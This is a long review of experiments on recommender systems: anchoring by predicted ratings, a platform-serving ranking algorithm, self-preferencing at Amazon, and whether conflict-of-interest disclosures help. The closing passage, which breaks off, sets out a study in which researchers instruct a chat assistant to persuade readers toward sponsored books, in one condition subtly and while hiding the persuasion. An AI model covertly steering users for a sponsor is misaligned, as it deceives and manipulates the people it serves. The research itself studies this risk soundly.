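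A recommendation service can't use its own records to measure the true error of its predictions if everyone who rated a film saw a prediction first. It would need ratings from people who had not seen one. Adomavicius and colleagues collected such ratings before showing participants any predictions, and used them to train the recommender for their second experiment.

Recommenders also influence which items people rate at all. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) discusses this problem in the MovieLens datasets, which researchers use to test recommendation algorithms. The ratings were collected through a running recommender, so they may be mostly for films that its algorithms had already recommended. A common remedy is to weight each rating by the inverse of its chance of appearing in the data, so that a rating with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. This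 helps to correct for the films that people never rated, but it doesn't correct the ratings themselves, such as a 3.35 from someone who would otherwise have given a 3.

### Music systems of different accuracy

Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, studied how a recommender's track record affects trust and liking. They analysed data from 28 people, each of whom had rated 64 songs about three months earlier. Each person heard ten-second excerpts from their 15 favourite and 15 least favourite songs. Before each excerpt, they read either "You will like the upcoming song" or a message predicting dislike. The messages came from three systems that were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, but participants weren't told these rates. Participants rated each excerpt from 1 to 9 and rated their trust in the system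 after every ten excerpts.

Participants trusted the 80% accurate system most and the 20% accurate system least, and their trust ratings did not change significantly after the first ten excerpts. A wrong prediction of dislike also lowered their ratings of songs they liked by 0.78 points, and a wrong prediction of liking raised their ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55 points.

There is less evidence that people followed the cues more when they trusted the system. In the main analysis, the effect of the cues did not differ significantly between the three systems. Cheung and colleagues then adjusted each song's rating for the rating it received under the 50% system. After this adjustment, songs with a dislike cue scored 0.26 points lower under the 80% system than under the 20% system, while songs with a like cue did not differ significantly. This result needs replication because it appeared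 for only one kind of cue, in a second analysis of 28 people.

Anyone who reversed the 20% system's cues would have been right 80% of the time. Cheung and colleagues argue that participants implicitly learned to do this. Their evidence is a learning model's estimate that, under this system, people expected more from a song after a dislike cue than after a like cue. But the model calculates these expectations from participants' own ratings, and most of the system's dislike cues came before songs they liked. The model would probably have shown the same reversal even if participants had ignored the cues.

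The experiment varied how often the systems were wrong but not the direction of their errors. Each system predicted liking and disliking equally often, and its mistakes were evenly divided between the two. The experiment therefore doesn't test how people respond to a skewed recommender, such as one that predicts too often that listeners will enjoy a particular label's songs.

### Whether taste changes or only the answer

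People who give higher ratings after seeing a high prediction may not like the item any more than they otherwise would. They may just be moving their answer toward the prediction. Several results support this reading, including the sitcom experiment, where a prediction had about the same effect whether people saw it before or after the episode. A prediction shown afterward can't have changed how much people enjoyed the episode while watching it. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that anchoring probably occurs when people decide on their answer.

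Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), found that graphical displays of predictions biased ratings less than numerical ones, though none of the designs they tested removed the bias completely. The bias was larger when the prediction and the user's answer were in the same format, as we would expect if people partly carry the number over into their answer. The 2022 review adds that lists of recommended items had no detectable effect on later ratings unless the lists also showed predicted ratings.

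In the music experiment, Cheung and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity and found that alpha rhythms were weaker while people listened to songs they had previously said they liked. The cues changed people's ratings but had no detectable effect on alpha activity. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect, and alpha activity may reflect attention more than enjoyment.

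The song purchases are the best evidence against the idea that people only repeat the system's predictions. People can agree with a star rating without spending anything, but a buyer who names a higher price may have to pay it. She also answers in cents, so she can't copy the number of stars. But paying more does not prove that she enjoys the song more. She may think a high prediction means she will come to like the song, or she may be unsure what a song is worth and use the rating as a guide.

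To separate these explanations, researchers could hide the prediction and ask people for their opinion again a week later, or count how often they play the song. The 2022 review lists the persistence of these effects over days or weeks as an open question. Which explanation is right also affects how to interpret the ratings. If the streaming service's viewers really came to like the film more, 3.35 accurately records their taste, but it is still a poor guide to what people would think if they had seen no prediction. If only their answers changed, 3.35 also misstates the viewers' own taste.

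## A ranking algorithm that serves the platform as well as the user

The researchers who altered film and joke predictions gained nothing from the errors, but a commercial site often profits from the order in which it lists products. Outsiders struggle to measure how much this harms users because they can't see the site's algorithm and don't know exactly what each shopper wants. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, avoided both problems by using lotteries instead of products and writing the ranking algorithms for the experiment.

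Participants chose lotteries from ranked lists. The aligned algorithm ranked lotteries only by their value to the participant. The other also favoured lotteries that would be cheap for a platform to pay out. Participants knew there were two algorithms, but not what either was designed to do.

### Measuring what each person wanted

Schleef recruited participants in the United States in July 2024 and first asked them one question about risk. A computer would draw a sure amount at random between $0 and $10, and participants named the threshold above which they would take that amount instead of a lottery that paid $10 or nothing with equal probability. Someone who names $4 values the lottery as much as a sure $4, so $4 is her *certainty equivalent* for the lottery. The lottery pays $5 on average, so a threshold below $5 indicates risk aversion and one above $5 indicates a taste for risk.

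Of the 296 people who finished the experiment, 113 were risk-averse by this measure, 65 were neutral and 118 were risk-seeking. Schleef excluded 12 who named $0 or $10, leaving 284.

To predict how much each person would value other lotteries, Schleef assumed that the utility of *x* dollars has the form

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−ω) / (1 − ω)

where ω is the person's risk aversion: positive for risk-averse people, zero for neutral ones and negative for risk-seeking ones. The threshold *T* determines ω, because (*T*/10)^(1−ω) must equal ½ if the sure amount is exactly as good as the lottery. For someone with a threshold of $2.50, 1 − ω is ½, so her utility is proportional to the square root of the money.

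### What the platform's algorithm rewarded

Each round used a set of 20 lotteries with prizes of $10, $5 and nothing. The chance of $10 was never above a half, and neither was the chance of nothing. Participants saw only the ten lotteries that the current algorithm ranked highest. The aligned algorithm ranked them by the participant's expected utility. The platform's algorithm used this score:

platform score = scaled expected utility − scaled expected cost

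The scaled utility is the participant's expected utility divided by her utility from a sure $10, and the scaled cost is the average payout divided by $10. For the person with square-root utility, four possible lotteries would score as follows:

| Lottery | Average payout | Certainty equivalent | Scaled utility | Scaled cost | Platform score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sure $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.707 | 0.50 | 0.207 |
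| Even chance of $10 or $5 | $7.50 | $7.29 | 0.854 | 0.75 | 0.104 |
| Even chance of $5 or nothing | $2.50 | $1.25 | 0.354 | 0.25 | 0.104 |
| Even chance of $10 or nothing | $5.00 | $2.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.000 |

The user would much prefer an even chance of $10 or $5 to a sure $5, but the platform ranks the sure $5 higher because it costs $2.50 less on average, and in the ranking score that saving outweighs the user's loss of utility.

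The platform also gives the same score to "$10 or $5" as to "$5 or nothing", although anyone would prefer the former. This happens because a $10 prize has a scaled utility of 1 and a scaled cost of 1, so the chance of winning it cancels out of the score. If *p*₅ is the chance of winning $5, the formula reduces to

platform score = *p*₅ × (0.5^(1−ω) − 0.5)

The expression in brackets is positive for risk-averse people and negative for risk-seeking people. The algorithm therefore put the lotteries with the highest chance of $5 first for all risk-averse people and those with the lowest chance first for all risk-seeking people, regardless of how strong their risk preferences were. All lotteries would have tied for risk-neutral people, so Schleef randomly treated them as very slightly risk-averse or very slightly risk-seeking.

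Users' preferences thus affected the ranking less than the equal weights in the score suggest. The top-ranked lotteries also tended to pay about $5 on average for both groups. Risk-averse people saw something close to a sure $5, and risk-seeking people saw something close to an even gamble between $10 and nothing. The best lottery the rules allowed paid $7.50.

### What participants chose

Participants did ten rounds with each algorithm, in random order. A coloured label at the top of the screen read "Algorithm 1" or "Algorithm 2". Participants received $4 for taking part and a bonus from one randomly selected part of the experiment. If that part consisted of choices from lists, only one round counted towards the bonus.

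Participants chose the top lottery 44.6% of the time with the aligned algorithm and 21.3% of the time with the platform's. They went about two places further down the list on average with the platform's algorithm, but the lotteries they chose still paid $0.70 less per round on average, and the certainty equivalent was $0.57 lower.

Both figures are regression estimates for a risk-neutral person. By the same regression, someone with a threshold of $2.50 lost only about $0.05 in certainty equivalent, and someone with a threshold of $7.50 lost about $0.41. The first person, who is strongly risk-averse, lost little from the biased objective because the platform gave her cheap lotteries that suited her fairly well. The average loss in certainty equivalent across all participants was therefore probably below $0.57.

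Schleef concludes that participants relied on the rankings and adapted to each algorithm, but they may have adapted without learning anything about the algorithms. The list showed the odds of every lottery, so a participant could reject a poor lottery at the top just by reading its odds. A participant who chose the top lottery under the aligned algorithm may not have relied on the ranking either, because that lottery was the best one by her own measured preferences. Schleef would have needed a third list, in random order, to separate the effect of position from the appeal of the lotteries.

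Participants seem to have read both kinds of list in much the same way, since they took 17.9 seconds per round with the aligned algorithm and 18.1 with the platform's. Someone who had learned to trust the aligned algorithm could have saved time by taking the first lottery without reading the rest. But even with that algorithm, participants chose a different lottery more than half the time. Some may have been ignoring good advice, but Schleef estimated each person's preferences from a single answer, so others may have chosen a lottery that suited them better than the first.

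### Paying for the better algorithm

After 20 rounds, Schleef gave each participant $1 and a slider that set the chance of getting each algorithm for the last ten rounds. An even chance was free, and each percentage point away from it cost two cents, so guaranteeing either algorithm cost the whole dollar.

Suppose the aligned algorithm is worth $0.70 more per round to a participant. Spending her dollar raises her chance of getting it from 50% to 100%. Only one round counts for payment, so she pays $1 for an average gain of $0.35. She would break even only if the difference were $2, and Schleef had calculated that the algorithms' top recommendations differed by less than that for every possible risk preference. A bid of zero therefore maximised a participant's payoff. Saving time could have justified a higher bid, but the aligned algorithm saved almost no time.

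The average bid was $0.14 in favour of the aligned algorithm, counting money spent on the platform's algorithm as negative. A bid of that size raises the chance of getting the aligned algorithm from 50% to 57%, which is worth about $0.05 to someone who gains $0.70 per round from having it instead of the platform's. As a group, participants favoured the better algorithm but paid more than the improved odds were worth in money.

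Participants' gains in expected value, their time savings, their risk preferences and the order of the algorithms together explained only 3% of the variation in individual bids. Schleef had predicted that people close to risk neutrality would bid the most, because the platform's algorithm hurt them most. But bids tended to rise with people's taste for risk, from about $0.01 among those with thresholds of $3 or less to almost $0.40 among the small group with thresholds above $7. Risk-seeking people lost the most expected money, so some of them may have noticed that the platform's lotteries paid less.

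Schleef takes the weak link between bids and gains as a sign that participants judged the two algorithms only coarsely. That may be right, but the price was too high to test it well. Even if participants had known exactly how much they stood to gain, they should all have bid zero, and their bids would have been just as unrelated to their gains. A price of half a cent per percentage point would have been more informative. Certainty would then have cost $0.25, so people who gained more than $0.50 per round should have bought it and the rest should have bought nothing.

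### Letting users choose their algorithm

The experiment is relevant to a proposal to let users of large platforms choose who ranks what they see. Schleef traces the idea to the 1990s and, more recently, to Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who called it *middleware* in 2020. The social network Bluesky already offers something similar by letting users subscribe to different feeds. The European Union's Digital Markets Act instead forbids the largest platforms from *self-preferencing*, or favouring their own products in rankings.

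Middleware can protect users only if they recognise a better algorithm. Schleef's participants could partly protect themselves without recognising one, by skipping poor lotteries near the top, but they could not choose any of the ten lotteries the algorithm had left out. If users' willingness to pay depends little on quality, a company that improves its ranking can't expect to earn much more from it.

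Schleef suggests that platforms could sell better recommendations, since the average bid was positive. That might help users who pay, but it would also give platforms a reason to make their free recommendations worse.

This assumes that people choose products somewhat as they choose lotteries. Schleef compares a lottery's odds to a product's user ratings. One kettle may have mostly four-star reviews and another a mix of fives and ones, and a cautious buyer may prefer the first even if the averages are equal. But lotteries differ only in their odds, while kettles also differ in price, size and looks. Schleef argues that people who can't value a better ranking in such a simple setting will find it even harder on a real site.

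They might, but real shoppers use the same site for years and find out whether their purchases were any good. Schleef's participants had ten rounds with each algorithm before bidding and didn't learn what they had won until the end of the experiment.

### Learning which positions to trust

Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, gave people this kind of feedback. Participants chose from a list of ten "products", each worth the sum of two bonuses. The list showed one bonus, which averaged 20 points. Participants had to click on a product to see the other, which averaged 40 points, and each click deducted one point. The hidden bonus is like the quality of a hotel room, which a traveller can't judge from the search page.

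People might click mostly on products near the top because looking further down takes effort, or because they believe that the best products come first. The difference matters if a platform starts to promote bad products, since people can revise that belief but scrolling will still take effort. To separate the two explanations, Fong and colleagues told one group of participants that the order was random. They gave a second group a random order and a third an order with the best hidden bonuses mostly first, and told neither group how the list was ordered.

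All three groups, 961 participants in total, clicked more on products near the top. The group shown the best products first did so most, although it had started out no different from the others. Over ten rounds, its members had learned that the first product was usually good. The researchers estimated that beliefs accounted for 65% of the difference in this group's click rates between the first and tenth positions, and effort for 35%.

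A second experiment had 3,533 participants, 20 products and 15 rounds. Some lists began with the best products first, then changed without warning after five or ten rounds. Some of these became random, and others became self-preferencing, with the two worst products moved to the top and the rest still in roughly best-first order.

In the first round after their list switched to random order in round 11, participants had little way of knowing that it had changed. They clicked on the top product as often as people whose list was still good, and 50% more often than people who knew their list was random. When the products they clicked on turned out to be poor, they looked further down the list, and over several rounds they changed where they looked first.

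They learned about one position at a time. In the group whose list stayed best-first throughout, a good product in second place made people more likely to click on second place in the next round, but had no detectable effect on first or third place. To model this, Fong and colleagues assumed that people begin by expecting 40 points everywhere and revise their expectation for a position each time they click there. After *n* clicks with an average hidden bonus of *b̄*, the expectation is

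expected bonus = (144 × 40 + 11*n* × *b̄*) / (144 + 11*n*)

The 144 is the variance of the hidden bonus, and the 11 is the researchers' estimate of how uncertain people were about each position at the start, also expressed as a variance. Under this formula, experience with a position counts as much as the initial expectation only after about 13 clicks on it.

The formula also gives old and new clicks equal weight. Suppose someone finds 60 points in first place five times, which raises her expectation from 40 to 45.5. If the platform then moves bad products there and she finds 20 points each time, it takes five more clicks to bring her expectation back to 40. A platform with a history of good rankings can therefore exploit that history for a while. Someone who suspected that the algorithm had changed would presumably give more weight to recent clicks, but the model doesn't include this possibility.

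Fong and colleagues used their models to simulate a switch from the best-first list to the self-preferencing one. In the model where people learn, their average surplus (earnings minus search costs) falls by 0.84%. In a model that attributes all clicking near the top to effort, it falls by 3.3%. The researchers note that 0.84% is somewhat too low because the simulated shoppers had not finished learning the good ranking when it changed.

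The loss is also small because the shift was mild and selective. Only two of 20 products were out of place, and anyone who learned to skip them found the best product in third position. Participants whose list became self-preferencing after round five earned slightly more per round (69.0 points) than those whose list became random (68.1). Skipping a few items would not have avoided the bias in Schleef's platform algorithm, because it applied its own objective to the whole list and hid half the lotteries.

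In both experiments, people's choices adjusted better than their explicit judgments. After the last round, Fong and colleagues asked participants to predict the hidden bonus in first, tenth and twentieth place. The share who gave the same answer for all three was about equal in every group, even though people had clicked as if they knew some positions were better. The evidence for a gap between behaviour and belief is limited, because a correct answer earned only about two cents and the researchers suspect the question confused some people. If the gap is real, asking users to rate or choose between algorithms would miss some of what they have learned.

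### Amazon's own brands

It is difficult even to establish that a ranking on a real site is biased. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record what a panel of shoppers saw. They found that Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, ranked higher than products that looked similar in the data, and estimated the extra prominence at 30% to 60% of what sponsored products received.

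This may mean that Amazon favours its brands, or that shoppers like them for reasons missing from the data. Schleef cites simulations by Reimers and Waldfogel in which comparing rank with observable characteristics in this way gave no reliable evidence of bias in either direction.

The same researchers then ran a field experiment that hid Amazon's brands from shoppers on the site. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025), the latest version of the study, reports that shoppers bought similar products instead and did not search more or turn to other sites. The researchers estimate that removing the brands would lower consumer welfare by 5.5%, because some shoppers prefer them. An earlier version by Farronato and colleagues put the loss at 5.4% and attributed about a tenth of it to other sellers raising their prices.

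Moving Amazon's brands down the search results would not help shoppers on average either, according to the same research. Some would see more of what they want, but those who like Amazon's brands would have to look harder for them. The evidence for this is less direct than the rest because the experiment hid the brands, and the effect of moving them presumably comes from the researchers' model. One of the three researchers, Fradkin, joined Amazon in August 2025. Farronato and colleagues say that the research was complete by then and that they have not discussed later changes with him.

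The result does not show that self-preferencing is generally harmless. Amazon's brands may be good value for many of the people who see them first, just as a near-certain $5 suited Schleef's most risk-averse participants. A platform that promoted its own brands after they had become worse or more expensive could do much more harm. Fong and colleagues' participants needed several rounds to adjust to such a change, even though every click revealed a product's exact value.

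## Disclosure and warnings: paid advisers and sponsored shopping agents

Schleef did not tell participants that one of the algorithms favoured the platform, and Fong and colleagues did not warn theirs that the order of the products had changed. People might cope better if someone told them. Policymakers seem to think so, since virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*.

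The case for relying on disclosure is that it leaves the decision to the person receiving the advice. In his doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain cites US senator Philip Hart, who argued in 1975 that disclosure was a sufficient response to politicians' conflicts of interest because voters could then judge whether a conflict had influenced an official. Similarly, a shopper who learns that a brand paid for the top position can give that recommendation less weight, or follow it anyway if she likes the brand.

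Cain replies that disclosure works only if people can estimate how much the conflict of interest has influenced the advice and correct for it, and if disclosure itself does no harm. He and his colleagues tested these conditions using jars of coins.

### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students act as estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from a metre away and guessed how much money it held. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, which an estimator read before guessing.

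An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if the guess was more than $5 off. In one group, advisers had the same pay scale. In the other two, advisers earned more the higher the estimator's guess was above the true value, from $1 if it was at least 50 cents too high to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. For example, if a jar held $18 and the estimator guessed $21.20, the estimator earned $2 and the adviser $4.50. In one of these two groups, a note in large bold type under each suggestion disclosed how the adviser earned money. The experimenters paid everyone for one randomly chosen jar.

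| Averages in dollars | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Suggestion minus guess | 2.27 | 3.35 | 6.02 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
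| Estimator's earnings per jar | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per jar | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.86 |

*(The fourth row subtracts the third from the second. Cain omitted two suggestions from one adviser, of one cent and $4,000.)*

Disclosure made advisers exaggerate more, raising their average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators subtracted only $2.67 more than they did without disclosure, so their guesses rose by $1.33. That rise could be due to chance, but the increase in estimators' errors was statistically significant. The fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

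It is hard to say what a good correction would have been in the jar experiment. The jars held $18.16 on average, and most people underestimated the amount, so exaggerated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice. The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, but estimators still made larger errors because disclosure increased the variance of their guesses. Cain acknowledges that discounting the advice could lead people away from the right answer in this experiment.

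### A second test with house prices

Cain's second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about four houses that had sold in Pittsburgh for an average of $190,384. Estimators saw a photograph, a map and basic facts about each house. Advisers also saw its tax valuation and the sale prices of comparable homes. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and both learned the previous sale price before the third and fourth. Advisers who had to disclose their incentive copied out a sentence about it by hand.

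When advisers gained from high guesses, their average suggestion was $236,138 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, by about $14,000, but advisers had raised their suggestions by about $19,000. Estimators' average guess rose from $221,209 to $229,605, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures do not add up exactly, probably because some data were missing and nine advisers each served two estimators. Estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, a statistically significant drop. When advisers gained from accuracy, estimators earned $1.86.

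Feedback did not noticeably help estimators in either experiment, but they received only two or three rounds of it, which gave them little chance to learn. House buyers usually get less feedback. Cain points out that they seldom find out what the houses they turned down sold for.

### Why it is hard to know how much to discount

Suppose an estimator takes a weighted average of her own guess and the advice:

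estimate = (1 − *w*) × own guess + *w* × advice

If her own guess is right on average and the advice is too high by *E*, her estimate is too high by *w* × *E*. Disclosure may lower *w*, the weight she gives to the advice, but in these experiments it also raised *E*. The bias in her estimate therefore falls only if

*w* after / *w* before < *E* before / *E* after

In the house experiment, advisers' suggestions exceeded their own private estimates by $31,351 without disclosure and by $51,562 with it. The first amount is 61% of the second, so estimators would have had to reduce the weight they gave to advice by more than 39% for disclosure to help them. For the jars, where the exaggeration rose from $3.32 to $7.10, they would have had to reduce it by more than 53%.

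Giving less weight to advice also wastes the adviser's better information. An estimator would do better to subtract the exaggeration, but she would need to know its size, and the disclosure gives only its direction. The size also varied greatly between advisers. With disclosure, the standard deviation of the exaggeration was $52,628, slightly more than its average. An estimator who knew the average and subtracted it from an honest adviser's suggestion would end up more than $50,000 too low.

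People find it hard to ignore a number even when they know it is misleading. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which he and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, some that it came from someone who wanted a low one, and others that it was random or that its source might have had an unspecified motive. High suggestions led to higher answers than low ones, and the warnings had no significant effect. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) summarises research on numerical advice, which found that people moved their estimates by almost 50% for advice they considered perfect and by about 10% for advice they considered bad.

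People may also doubt that a disclosed conflict affects their own adviser. Cain cites a survey in which many patients accepted that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor. He suggests that patients might even trust a doctor more after she reveals that a drug company funds her research, because she seems open and knowledgeable.

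### Why advisers exaggerated more

Cain offers two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate to compensate because they expect estimators to discount their advice, which he calls *strategic exaggeration*. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (*moral licensing*). Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both in later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and again concluded that disclosure can backfire.

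*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes experiments from other laboratories, some of which found that disclosure helped and some of which suggest that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce its harmful effects. Cain and Banker argue that the positive results often come from experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They may be right, but Cain is defending his own finding, and his experiments were unrealistic in the other direction because advisers were anonymous and risked nothing by exaggerating. A doctor or broker who misleads clients can lose them or face a lawsuit.

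Evidence from medicine is mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites a study in which a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for both branded and generic versions, so doctors did not just switch to cheaper equivalents. Another study found that, in states that published drug companies' payments to doctors, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

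Moral licensing works by easing guilt, so it can affect a shopping site's algorithm only through the people who build it. They could still respond strategically, for example by moving sponsored products further up the page when a label reduces clicks on them. If they leave the algorithm unchanged, disclosure is more likely to help. If the house estimators had subtracted the larger discount, $25,609, from the advice that advisers gave without disclosure, their average guess would have been about $210,500. That is still too high, but closer to the true prices than the $221,209 they actually guessed. This calculation probably overstates the benefit, because some of the larger discount must have been a reaction to more extreme advice.

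### Large and small investors

Share analysts' ratings, which run from "strong sell" to "strong buy", have a well-known bias towards "buy". Analysts' employers earn more commission from "buy" ratings, since anyone can buy a share but mostly only its owners can sell it. The incentive is stronger for *affiliated* analysts, whose bank also *underwrites* the company they rate (helps it sell new shares or bonds). Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, studied how investors on the New York Stock Exchange responded to analysts' ratings.

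The working paper *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004) covers analysts' stock ratings from 1993 to 2002. Fewer than 5% were "sell" or "strong sell". On a scale from 1 to 5, unaffiliated analysts gave an average rating of 3.76, and affiliated analysts gave about a quarter of a point more. An investor who followed either group's ratings literally would have done worse than the market, and worse still by following the affiliated analysts.

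The researchers could not see who was trading, so they counted trades below $20,000 as small investors' and trades above $50,000 as large investors'. They then measured how many trades the buyer had initiated and how many the seller had:

trade imbalance = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

Sixty buys and 40 sells give an imbalance of 0.2. To find unusual trading, they subtracted the average imbalance for that share, type of investor and year, and divided by the standard deviation.

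| Rating | Small investors | Large investors |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Bought | No unusual trading |
| Hold | No unusual trading | Sold |

Large investors discounted analysts' ratings by about one step, which is a sensible way to correct a roughly constant shift. They also allowed for the selective part of the bias by buying after "strong buy" ratings from unaffiliated analysts but not after positive ratings from affiliated ones. Small investors followed both groups equally.

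Small investors may not have known which analysts were affiliated. The information was public, but it did not appear beside the rating as it would on a labelled advertisement. Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that this lack of knowledge can't fully explain small investors' trading, because they could have discounted all analysts' ratings without knowing who was affiliated. They could also have favoured firms that never underwrite, which are easy to identify and had the least inflated ratings, but their trading showed no unusual response to those firms' ratings.

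The comparison is imperfect because an institution that splits a large order into small ones counts as a small investor, and large and small investors differ in much more than how they read ratings. Other evidence still points the same way. W. P. Carey School's *Analyze this* (2006) describes a study of more than 50,000 reports by 2,794 analysts. Large and small traders both reacted to the advice, but the larger ones tended to make more money from it.

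Cain expects disclosure to help experienced professionals who deal with the same conflicts repeatedly, and large investors fit that description. For everyone else, reducing the conflict itself may be more effective. Dong found in a thesis that small traders' profits rose after a settlement with investment banks, along with related rules, weakened analysts' conflicts of interest. However, the thesis compares earlier and later years, so other changes in the market could explain the rise.

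### Whether disclosure changes trust in a shopping agent

Disclosure by a shopping site can change how much people trust the site, whether they detect a bias, and what they buy. These need not change together. A shopper may trust a site less and still take its first suggestion, or may become suspicious of an honest site.

In *Effects of Recommendation Neutrality and Sponsorship Disclosure on Trust vs. Distrust*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2018) studied trust in *recommendation agents*, programs that suggest products to online shoppers. In a laboratory experiment in the United States, users trusted a neutral agent more, and distrusted it less, than a biased agent that disclosed its sponsorship. This comparison alone can't isolate the effect of the disclosure, because the two agents also differed in what they recommended.

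The researchers therefore also compared biased agents with each other. Trust rose only when an agent gave both a disclosure and explanations for its *organic* (unsponsored) recommendations, and even this combination did not significantly reduce distrust. A second experiment in Hong Kong confirmed the main results.

Combining disclosure with explanation may work because it tells users which recommendations the bias affects. Suppose a site marks two of ten laptops as sponsored and explains that it chose the other eight for their battery life. A shopper then has reason to trust those eight and doubt the sponsored ones. With disclosure alone, she would know that the site takes money but not why it recommended the other eight. It is also understandable that users still distrusted the agent, since it was still biased after the disclosure and explanation.

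Higher trust leaves users better informed if they place it only in the unsponsored recommendations, but a disclosure can also improve their opinion of the whole agent. *Effects of Sponsorship Disclosure on Perceived Integrity of Biased Recommendation Agents*, a laboratory experiment on the same kind of agent, found that disclosure made a biased agent seem more transparent, and that users who saw it as more transparent rated its integrity more highly. Users who already knew that sponsorship was common also felt less cheated after a disclosure, but users who knew little about it did not. A company that discloses its sponsors may therefore seem more honest without improving its recommendations.

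### Whether warnings help people detect bias

Xiao and Benbasat (2015), in *Designing Warning Messages for Detecting Biased Online Product Recommendations*, tested whether shoppers could tell agents that served the seller from agents that served the buyer. In their online experiment, a warning with no advice on how to check for bias led shoppers to correctly identify more biased agents, but also to misjudge more unbiased agents as biased. A warning with such advice increased correct identifications and reduced these misjudgments. The advice worked best when it stressed what shoppers stood to lose by ignoring it.

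In terms of signal detection theory, a bare warning had the effect expected of a lower criterion, while the advice improved people's ability to tell the two kinds of agent apart. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 20 of 100 shopping agents are biased:

| | Biased agents suspected (of 20) | Honest agents suspected (of 80) | Share of suspected agents that are biased |
|---|---|---|---|
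| No warning | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| Bare warning | 13 | 28 | 32% |
| Warning with advice on checking | 14 | 12 | 54% |

The bare warning helps people catch three more biased agents but also makes them suspect 12 more honest ones. Those needless suspicions matter little if a biased agent would sell someone a dangerous car seat. But when the only risk is paying slightly more for a kettle, shoppers may lose more by rejecting honest agents that would have saved them time.

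When individual products are labeled as sponsored, the shopper no longer has to work out which ones are, but she still has to judge how much worse a product is likely to be because of the sponsorship.

### Whether disclosure changes what people buy

Some evidence suggests that people adjust for a recommender's bias in the right direction when they know who is paying. Kim, Maslowska and Tamaddoni (2019) studied sponsored product reviews in a randomised experiment. When a review was positive, disclosing the sponsorship made readers more suspicious of the reviewer's motives and lowered their opinion of the product and their intention to buy it. Disclosure had none of these effects when the review was negative. This makes sense, because a sponsor is unlikely to pay for criticism, so readers have no reason to discount it.

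The result does not show that readers discounted by the right amount. A sponsored review may praise a good product, and a reader who rejects it can end up with a worse one. To judge the discount, researchers would need to know how good each product was for each reader, as Cain knew the sale prices of the houses. Readers also give up nothing by stating an intention, so it is useful to observe choices between actual products, as in the labelled condition of the book-selling experiment in the next section.

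People may still follow advice when they trust it less. Cain argues that when an adviser discloses a personal interest, the listener can feel pressure to satisfy it. A client who learns that her broker earns a commission may feel that refusing to buy would deprive him of income or imply that he is dishonest. Shoppers probably feel less of this pressure from a website, because they can ignore the site without offending anyone.

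A shopper may see a warning and do nothing about it. UBC News' *Personalized online product recommendations may be more deceptive than they seem* (2018) describes research by Xiao and a colleague in which people who did not look further into a site's recommendations were more likely to be misled by biased ones, even if the site had warned them to check. Those who looked further may already have been more careful shoppers, so the difference may not be entirely due to checking. The researchers could isolate the effect of checking by requiring a randomly chosen group to compare products elsewhere before buying.

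## Chat assistants told to sell particular books

A shopping site usually promotes a sponsored product by moving it up the page without changing its description. A chat assistant writes its own description of everything it recommends, so a company can have it praise one product and find fault with the others. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much difference this makes.

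### Five ways to promote a book

The researchers recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks, and asked each of them to choose one book to receive after the experiment. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles, taken from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, at an average price of $7.40. About a fifth of the books that each participant saw were "sponsored". No publisher had paid for this, and a computer picked the books at random. There were five conditions:

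- *Search placement*: participants used an ordinary search page with ten results, and the two sponsored books came first, without a label.
- *Chat placement*: participants described what they wanted to a chat assistant, which showed five books at a time. The sponsored book came first, but the assistant described all five neutrally.
- *Persuasion*: the layout was the same, but the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade participants to choose sponsored books.
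- *Persuasion with labels*: the researchers also warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored".
- *Concealed persuasion*: there were no labels, and the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade subtly and hide that it was doing so.

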